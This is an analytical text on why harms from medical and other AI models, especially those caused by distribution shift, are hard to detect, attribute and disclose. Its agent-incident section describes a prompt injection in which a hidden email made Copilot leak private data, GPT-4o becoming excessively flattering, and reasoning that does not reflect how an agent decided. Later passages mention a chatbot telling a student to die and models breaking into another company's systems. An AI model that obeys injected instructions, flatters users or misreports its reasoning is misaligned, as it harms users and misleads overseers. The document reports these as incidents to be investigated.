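A model can also change the outcomes that people later use to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre uses a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients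 it would have helped most.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the centre sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the centre treated everyone, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survived for six months. Under the new policy, 70 of the slow group still survive but only 30 of the fast group do. Twenty more people have died. The model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.70 because fast growth now predicts death more reliably, so a team that monitored only the model's accuracy would report an improvement.

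A model can also look worse than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy stayed constant while doctors acted on its alerts increasingly often. When the chance of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, the usual calculation was off by about 40% for the model's sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) and by about 65% for the share of alerts that were right. They propose a correction that estimates what would have happened without the treatment. It works well in their simulations but requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which hospitals often lack.

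### The Epic Sepsis Model

Researchers have studied few deployed medical models as closely as the sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American maker of medical record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). This version was a regression that combined vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and other data into a score, and Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

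*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a model already in use at hundreds of US hospitals on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18%), only about one in eight of whom had sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, according to Epic, the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and "who otherwise might have been missed". Epic was comparing its model with no model, whereas the Michigan team criticized it mainly for falling short of the accuracy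 Epic had advertised. A model can fall far short of its advertised accuracy and still find patients whom doctors missed. But staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of the 183 patients, and the alerts would have helped only if staff acted on them.

Epic and the Michigan researchers tested the model differently, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, while the Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores from after that moment. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained its model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. It would take further analysis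 to separate the effects of these definitions from those of a new hospital.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study that tested how much the model relied on doctors' own suspicions, using its scores for 77,000 patients. The AUROC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, so an alert after that point adds little to what staff would have done without it.

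*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two Houston emergency departments. Across 145,885 visits, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its recommended six-hour window, and half of its correct alerts came after sepsis had begun. Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

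COVID-19 caused a sudden distribution shift for the sepsis model. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first case with the third week after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

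Some of that increase would have occurred even without additional alerts. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone, and the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been 14%. The additional alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill, but the study did not measure accuracy. The nurses noticed the change because alerts interrupt their work. If the virus had instead caused the model to miss more cases, they would have had fewer interruptions and probably would not have complained.

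Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method based on decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals had adopted it, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, and the second performed better at all four.

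| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds matter more for patient safety than the AUROC does. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and to the staff this would look like a welcome drop in alerts.

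Selective labels and self-fulfilling predictions both affect this study. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whom both the model and the doctors missed, and who was never treated, does not count as a case. Alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that then confirmed the model's predictions. This second effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and all four systems had already used the older model's alerts.

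### What one hospital could detect

These validation studies measured accuracy or the number of alerts. None estimated how many people died because the model performed worse on unfamiliar patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues say they did not design their study to measure effects on mortality, but their data show how hard such effects would be to detect.

MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, recorded 1,850 sepsis cases between October 2023 and October 2024, and 168 of these patients, about 9%, died in hospital. If a shift made the model worse the following year and mortality rose by one percentage point as a result, about 18 more patients would die, which would cause a scandal if anyone could identify those extra deaths.

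But deaths also vary by chance. If they are independent of one another, the standard error of the difference between two years is roughly the square root of the two counts added together:

√(168 + 168) ≈ 18

The extra deaths therefore amount to about one standard error. Researchers usually require about two before they rule out chance, so the hospital would have only about a one in six chance of detecting the increase. Even if its care had not changed, it would see a rise of 18 or more about once every six years.

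Pooling data across hospitals helps because the number of extra deaths grows in proportion to the number of patients, while the standard error grows only with the square root of the number of patients. Eight hospitals of this size would treat 14,800 sepsis patients a year. A one-percentage-point rise in mortality would mean 148 extra deaths against a standard error of about 52. That ratio of 2.8 gives roughly an 80% chance of detection.

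Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the same shift reaches all eight hospitals in the same year. If only one of them opened a cancer ward, its 18 extra deaths would be harder to find in the pooled figures than in its own. A bad flu season or a shortage of nurses could also raise mortality by a point, so the hospitals would see a rise without knowing that the model had caused it.

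By the same arithmetic, a rise in mortality of about three percentage points at a hospital the size of MetroHealth, or some 50 more deaths in a year, would usually stand out. The lack of a comparison therefore mainly hides small harms spread over many hospitals.

### Evidence that alerts save lives

A one-point rise is plausible only if sepsis alerts substantially affect survival. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies that reported deaths and found that patients in departments with an alert system were about 19% less likely to die (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). For electronic alerts alone, the risk ratio was 0.78.

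If the overall ratio held at MetroHealth, 9% mortality with alerts would correspond to about 11% without them, and the alerts would prevent around 40 deaths a year. A shift that halved this benefit would cause roughly the one-point rise in the calculation above. Mortality would still be lower than without alerts, so the model would look successful when compared with having no model.

But the evidence for that benefit is weak. Only one of the 22 studies in the review was a randomized trial, and most of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts. Yasir Tarabichi, a MetroHealth physician, lists the problems with such comparisons in a presentation to the Ohio Hospital Association (Tarabichi, 2021, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*). People work differently when they know someone is watching, and recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall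 over time even without alerts, partly because hospitals diagnose milder cases. Many hospitals also introduced new treatment protocols along with the alerts. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies that found no significant effect on mortality, and another of 36 studies that found a 29% reduction.

The one randomized trial, at MetroHealth, tested the first version of Epic's model, which performed poorly at Michigan. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studied 598 emergency patients who triggered the alert between August and December 2019. The system showed the alert to staff and notified a pharmacist for 285 patients, and recorded it without showing it to staff for the other 313. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the other group. Over the next 28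 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

The trial was too small to show whether the alerts reduced deaths. Thirteen patients (4.6%) died in hospital in the alert group and 25 (8.0%) in the other group. If the alerts had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. A trial would need roughly 1,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and about 27,000 to have the same chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 9% and 10%. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a second randomized trial, in Thailand, where alerts also led to faster antibiotics. The sepsis studies in that review that reported effects on mortality were not randomized.

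The MetroHealth result is compatible with the poor validation at Michigan because the two studies measured different things. Tarabichi told Contagion, in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, that a validation study measures how well the model does, while the trial tested whether a physician does better with it. A mediocre score can be useful if it prompts a pharmacist to call a busy doctor. But the trial ended before COVID-19 arrived, so it provides no evidence about how any later shift affected the benefit.

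### Checking a model before relying on it

MetroHealth ran Epic's model silently for nine months before acting on its scores, a kind of trial that Finlayson and colleagues recommend. The alert would have come before antibiotics in about 54% of cases, which persuaded the staff that it could save time. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without any internal validation, citing a study by Nong and colleagues (2025) of how US hospitals evaluate predictive models. All four systems in Wong and Currey's study had tuned the second version to local data, so its good results may not carry over to hospitals that don't tune it.

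A silent test measures accuracy, but to measure harm, a hospital also has to show the alerts for some patients and hide them for others. This becomes harder once staff depend on the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side but could not, because the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding alerts at random raises ethical concerns once the alerts are part of standard care. Randomizing is therefore easiest when the model is new. MetroHealth did not yet know whether the alerts would help and lacked the resources to introduce them for everyone at once, so it used the last digit of each patient's ID number to decide who would get them.

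## Tracing a noticed harm to a shift

A randomized test can show that a model harms patients on average without showing which patients it harmed. Public records usually start with one injured person, so an investigator has to work backwards from the injury to the model's training data.

### Four links between an injury and a shift

A hypothetical hospital checks chest X-rays for pneumonia using a model trained almost entirely on adults. The model clears a six-year-old, a doctor looks at the same image and sends the child home, and two days later the child is in intensive care. Before anyone can record this as a generalization failure, an investigator has to establish four links, each made harder to establish by the fact that a doctor made the final decision.

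| Link | Question for the investigator | How the doctor's role can break the link |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurred during use | Was the model's result part of this child's care? | The hospital has no record of whether the doctor read the result. |
| The device caused the harm | Would the child have stayed in hospital if the device had given the right answer? | The doctor also saw the image and might have sent the child home anyway. |
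| The model caused the device's error | Did the model misread a good image? | A technician may have taken a blurred image, or the doctor may have misunderstood a correct result. |
| The shift caused the model's error | Would the model have recognised the same pneumonia in an adult? | The doctor used an adult model on a child, so the hospital files the case as misuse. |

Investigators may be unable to establish the second link even when the doctor cooperates, because the doctor may not know what they would have decided without the model. If investigators could establish each link in two-thirds of the cases that got that far, they would establish all four in (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, of cases. This is the pass rate for attribution in the cough app example, so most attributions can fail even if no single link is especially difficult to establish.

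### Injuries during sinus surgery

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning. The US Food and Drug Administration received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in roughly the three years before the announcement and at least 100 after it, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The reports describe at least ten injured patients. Two had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

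The increase is suggestive, but nobody has published how many operations used the system in each period. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong.

The third link is also uncertain. Acclarent describes the machine learning feature as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the injury reports instead allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were, and other software may track the instruments. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a software version that could show the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", which could refer to a learned model or to ordinary code. The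 recall notice does not connect the fault with either stroke.

Neither lawsuit, as Reuters describes them, alleges a distribution shift. One claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. If so, the model could have made frequent errors even on patients who closely resembled those in its training data.

### The US device database

The TruDi reports are in the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of 823 AI devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

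They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type implies a lower figure, since the top four types account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. The reports are still highly concentrated, with 319 for a system that identifies microbes and 275 for the Dario blood glucose monitor. These products aren't necessarily the most dangerous, since the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

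The location of the event is missing from all 943 reports, and the date from 32%. In 73%, nobody stated whether the person reporting was a health professional. An investigator who wanted to compare the patients with the training population could not tell which hospital or region to start with.

The database classifies two of the events as deaths, both of Dario users. One user's wife reported the death, and the report later clarified that it was unrelated to the device. The other user's husband said that she had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the device was involved. Both cases fail at the second link. Another report, classified as an injury, concerns HeartFlow, a company that analyses heart scans. Its analysis cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment, but HeartFlow found that one of its analysts had made the mistake, not the software.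 Reporting errors can hide harm, but misclassified reports like these make AI devices look more harmful than the evidence supports.

MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. These categories describe what happened to one device or one patient, whereas a distribution shift is a difference between groups. Babic and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the model hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients with that score have the disease, something is clearly wrong, and no report about a single patient would reveal it.

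Some generalization failures may still be in the database, classed as malfunctions. The microbe system compares a sample with a library of known profiles, and many of its misidentifications seem to come from limitations in that library. A microbe missing from the library is a fairly clear example of an unfamiliar case. But only three of the 319 reports about the system are classed as injuries, and Babic and colleagues could not tell how serious the errors were or whether the AI was responsible.

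More recent reports have the same weakness. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed these episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on how the data was displayed, but declined to explain each incident fully, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

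### What "usage" can hide

A recall is better evidence of a device problem than a single report, because the manufacturer has decided to act. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries and sorted the problems using a standard set of codes.

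| Problem reported | Devices with this problem | Of these, recalled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usage | 31 | 12 |
| Software | 38 | 11 |
| Output | 26 | 10 |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 |

Usage problems were the most common type among recalled devices, but by only one device, and software problems were more common than usage problems among all 903 devices. Ren and colleagues write that usage problems "most often triggered recalls", but their data don't establish this. They recorded whether anyone had reported a problem with a device, which may not be why the manufacturer recalled it. They found no matching report or safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

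The usage code covers failures to use a device as its manufacturer expected. One Dario user got a false result from an expired test strip, which has nothing to do with distribution shift. But the code could also apply to the doctor who used an adult X-ray model on a child, which gave the model an unfamiliar kind of patient. If a database records only that the doctor departed from the instructions, it will hide a generalization failure.

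Ren and colleagues suggest that usage problems may arise when hospitals use devices in settings unlike the original ones, but they did not test this. Testing it would require reading the individual reports and comparing the patients with those in each device's training data. Until someone does that, the usage figure shows only that some usage problems could be generalization failures.

In another study of recalls, which MedTech Dive covered in August 2025, the most common causes were instead diagnostic or measurement errors. The study examined 950 AI devices, 60 of which had been recalled. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because "measurement error" describes what went wrong and "usage" describes what the user did. The child's missed pneumonia could be classified as either, and neither label would show that the patient differed from the training population.

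### Splitting a fall in accuracy

With enough data, researchers can investigate the fourth link for a whole group of patients. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide a model's loss of accuracy into three parts, attributed to an increase in hard but familiar cases, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and unfamiliar cases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the patients in the X-ray model's original hospital had healthy lungs apart from any pneumonia, and 20% had chronic lung disease. The model was right for 95% of the first group and 65% of the second, or 89% overall. At a new hospital, each of these groups makes up 40% of patients, and the other 20% are children. A local infection also looks unusual in patients with chronic lung disease, which lowers the model's accuracy for them to 55%. Its accuracy for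 children is 50%.

| Step | Calculation | Accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original hospital | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% | 89% | |
| More hard but familiar cases: half the adults now have chronic lung disease | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 65% | 80% | 9 points |
| Changed relation: the local infection looks different | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 55% | 75% | 5 points |
| Unfamiliar cases: children join the adults | 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% | 70% | 5 points |

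Nine points of the 19-point fall, from 89% to 70%, come from having more patients of a kind for which the model was always less accurate. The population has shifted, but these patients resemble some in the training data, so this part of the fall is not a generalization failure in the strict sense. A study that reported only the total fall would overstate how badly the model generalizes.

The two middle rows of the table use a shared population, made up of the kinds of patients found in both hospitals. In general, if A(m, r) is the model's accuracy on a mix of patients m when inputs and outcomes have the relation r, then

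total fall = [A(old, old) − A(shared, old)] + [A(shared, old) − A(shared, new)] + [A(shared, new) − A(new, new)]

The example uses the new hospital's adults as the shared population. Cai and colleagues instead train a second model to predict which population each case came from. They give more weight to cases whose origin is hard to predict, since these are common in both populations. Another choice of shared population would divide the 19 points differently. Cai and colleagues found that this choice had little effect on their broad conclusions, but they concede that the division between the first and last terms is somewhat arbitrary.

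They tested the method on shifts whose causes they already knew. In one test, a model predicted from census data whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs, though it affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

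This test also shows that the type of shift depends on which inputs the model uses. Without education as an input, people with identical records had different chances of having a job depending on their state, which looks like concept shift. Adding education turns the same difference between states into a difference in the inputs, which is covariate shift. Two competent investigators could therefore label the same failure differently.

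The method also cannot show whether the shift caused a particular patient's error. Out of every 1,000 patients in the new hospital, 400 have chronic lung disease, and the model is wrong about 180 of them. At its old accuracy it would have been wrong about 140. If the changed relation added errors without preventing any, it caused 40 of the 180, or 22%, but nothing identifies which 40. A patient who sued over one of these errors would struggle to show that the shift was the likely cause.

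### Who has the data

The calculation requires inputs and confirmed outcomes from both populations, along with the model's prediction for each case. The developer has the training data but may never learn what happened to a hospital's patients. The hospital has its own records but usually not the developer's, and its outcomes may be incomplete because of selective labels. An injured patient or a journalist usually has neither. Even the Michigan researchers, who had patient records and the sepsis model's scores, did not isolate the effect of a shift.

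Published summaries seldom supply the missing information. Manufacturers reported no bias assessment for 631 of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices (91%), according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Such an assessment could at least show outsiders which groups of patients the device served less well. Without one, they may not know that the X-ray model performed worse on children, let alone how much of a fall in accuracy this explains.

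### Incidents involving AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers, leave a different kind of evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out what an investigator would need:

- Activity logs, including the instructions the agent received, the web pages or files it read, its written reasoning and its actions.
- System documentation and access, including the exact model version, its settings and a history of changes, so that investigators can try to reproduce the incident.
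- Information about the tools, including what they allowed the agent to do, any errors, and their state before and after the incident.

With these records, an investigator might be able to tell an agent that misread its instructions from one that was pursuing the wrong goal. To test for goal misgeneralization, the investigator would probably also need to run the same version of the agent in new situations where the intended goal and the suspected one lead to different actions.

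The cause of a failure can be hard to identify without logs, as with EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories don't include enough information to tell which happened.

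Companies may also delete the logs before anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. A harm noticed after two months could therefore be impossible to trace.

Even complete records may not show what caused a harm. An agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI had full access to the model and its training history but could say only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination.

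A label such as "distribution shift" can also be too broad to explain a failure. Paeth and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could record distribution shift as the cause of both, although engineers would need to fix a different problem in each case.

### When the cause stays unknown

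A sceptic can argue that if nobody can isolate the cause of a harm, nobody has shown that it was a generalization failure. This is a good argument against claims about particular cases. Every patient differs from the training data in some way, so anyone who looks for a shift after an injury will find one. Finding one doesn't explain the error without evidence that the shift caused it. The TruDi strokes and Zillow's write-down therefore don't belong on a list of documented generalization failures.

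Unexplained injuries don't show that generalization failures are rare. Babic and colleagues' dataset contains 84 reports classed as injuries, including the HeartFlow case, which the company attributed to an analyst. Distribution shifts could have caused anywhere from none to all of the other 83. The database lacks the information needed to narrow that range, and manufacturers hold much of it.

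## Commercial secrecy and selective reporting

The companies that make or use a model often have the best evidence about its failures, and they usually decide how much of it to publish. Journalists then choose which of the failures they hear about to cover. The incident databases mostly contain failures that companies disclosed and journalists reported.

### What a company gains and loses by disclosing

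A frank account of a failure states what went wrong, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that such an account helps people prevent the next failure, but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Fixing the problem also costs money. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said that stricter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

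Companies can also benefit from candour. A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that the request could improve OpenAI's standing with regulators and investors, and that stricter rules might hold back competitors with less money.

Leaving law and conscience aside, a company does better by disclosing a failure when

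cost of disclosing − benefit of disclosing < q × loss if someone else reveals it

where q is the chance that someone else will. If disclosure would cost $2 million on balance and exposure by others would cost $10 million, the company should disclose only if q is above 20%. A theft of customer data may well pass that test. A fall in a credit model's accuracy in one region almost certainly won't, because no outsider can measure it. The same calculation discourages companies from looking for failures, since one that never checks its model has nothing to disclose.

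Companies may find it easier to describe what other people did with their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long report on misuse by spyware vendors, state-sponsored groups and others, saying it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", according to the Florida radio station WDBO. In such a report, the blame falls on people outside the company, which may be one reason malicious use makes up so much of the incident databases.

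### How failures stay private

Trade secrecy allows a company to withhold the details an investigator would need to explain a model's errors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence although the judge had seen his risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The maker of COMPAS treated the weight given to each factor as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the answers that went into his score but not the calculation. No one had finished testing the program on Wisconsin's population, and the court required future reports to warn judges about this.

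Contracts can also prevent customers from describing problems they have seen. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between American health systems and makers of health-record software. Ten contained a clause that could keep a wide range of information about the software private. Doctors who noticed a dangerous fault had reason to fear that warning colleagues elsewhere would break the contract.

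Congress restricted these gag clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Makers of certified health-record software may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their own experience with it. The federal rule implementing this took effect in 2020 and also barred companies from enforcing older clauses that conflicted with it. Makers can still protect some intellectual property, and a company that sells only a diagnostic model may fall outside the law.

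Many disputes are settled before the evidence becomes public. In April 2024 Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose car had hit a highway barrier while Autopilot was steering. The terms stayed confidential. Federal investigators had already published their findings on that crash, but injured patients and rejected borrowers seldom have such a report to rely on. Arbitration also keeps disputes out of open court. In 2023 a federal judge in California sent several Tesla owners' claims about Autopilot to arbitration because their contracts required it.

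Employment terms can silence the engineers who know most about a failure. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

These cases prove that the barriers exist, but they don't indicate how many generalization failures lie behind them.

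### AI incidents in securities filings

Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings offer a partial check on what they choose to reveal. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. A language model sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or lack of robustness, and searched 18,229 filings by 328 companies for passages that warned of the same types. Human coders checked samples and largely agreed with the model.

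For each incident, the comparison needed one annual filing already in force and another filing from afterwards. That left 1,901 incidents.

| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In 55% of cases, the company had not warned of that type of risk beforehand. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk before or after. By contrast, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die that same month, Alphabet's filings had already warned of that kind of output.

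It is much easier for a company to warn of a type of risk than to admit that an incident happened. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes similar reticence outside securities law. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began recording official responses from developers and users of AI systems, and only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

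Most generalization failures would fall within the study's category of system failures, which also covers other errors and cyberattacks. Companies never disclosed the risk type for 33% of these incidents. That share fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26, but the drop may overstate the improvement. Nearly half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which a company can add without learning anything new about its models. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a precedent from cybersecurity. Official guidance in 2011 led companies to include warnings whatever their exposure, after which warnings became less closely linked to later breaches.

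Companies were also more likely to have disclosed the type of risk beforehand when they supplied the AI system (58% of incidents) than when they used someone else's (24%). Lenders and employers that buy a model and apply it to a new population are in the second group, and may not know enough about the training data to recognise the risk.

A company that did not disclose a risk before an incident was not necessarily concealing it. Zillow had to report its write-down because $304 million mattered to its shareholders, but a harm that costs outsiders $2 million may not matter to Alphabet's. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, but a single incident may be too small to be material to a company of its size. Allmendinger and colleagues do not treat the missing disclosures as violations of the law.

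The headline figure also depends on how finely the risks are sorted. The share never disclosed falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. The comparison excludes 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because they involve no company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, then privately owned, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

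Every incident in the study had already reached a public database, usually through the news, so the 1.7% figure is the rate at which companies reported events that outsiders mostly knew about anyway. The rate is probably lower for failures that only the company knows about.

### Events that make the news

AI incident databases record events, so they are unlikely to include the many harms from distribution shift that build up over months or years. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, which AIAAIC also expects to be "sudden". They add that the public may hear too much about sensational and easily understood cases, such as deepfakes, and too little about problems in how developers build and test models.

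Their own data fit this pattern. They examined 499 incidents involving generative AI and identified 14 ways a system or its users had failed. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents. None of the 14 is distribution shift. The closest is probably "unanticipated use", in which a developer fails to foresee a plausible application, and it accounts for only six incidents.

A generalization failure can still make the news if it is sudden and affects someone a reporter can name. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a failure of robustness and reliability. The mistake may not have involved a distribution shift, since a detector can also make mistakes on familiar objects.

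Suppose the detector had instead become slightly less accurate every winter because students wore thicker coats. Guards would search a few more bags each day, and some students would miss part of a lesson, but no single event would prompt a news report. The same would be true if a lender's model misjudged applicants from a region the lender had just entered. If the model wrongly rejected 5,000 people in a year and each paid $400 more for a loan elsewhere, they would lose $2 million in total without knowing why.

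Gradual harms can make up a small share of the record even when they are the most common kind. If there were 100 sudden harms and 900 gradual ones, and the news covered half of the sudden harms but only 1% of the gradual ones, the databases would receive 50 sudden cases and 9 gradual ones. Sudden harms would make up about 85% of the recorded cases but only 10% of all cases.

News coverage also varies by place and language. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Jiao and colleagues found 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's automated news monitor. They list uneven geographic coverage among the known weaknesses of such data. This bias is especially unhelpful for studying generalization failures, because the countries with the thinnest coverage are also where a model built on American data is most likely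 to be used on people unlike those in its training data.

Novelty probably affects press coverage too. A first wrongful arrest after a face recognition match is news, but the fiftieth may get only a paragraph in a local paper. A type of failure could therefore become less well documented just as it becomes routine.

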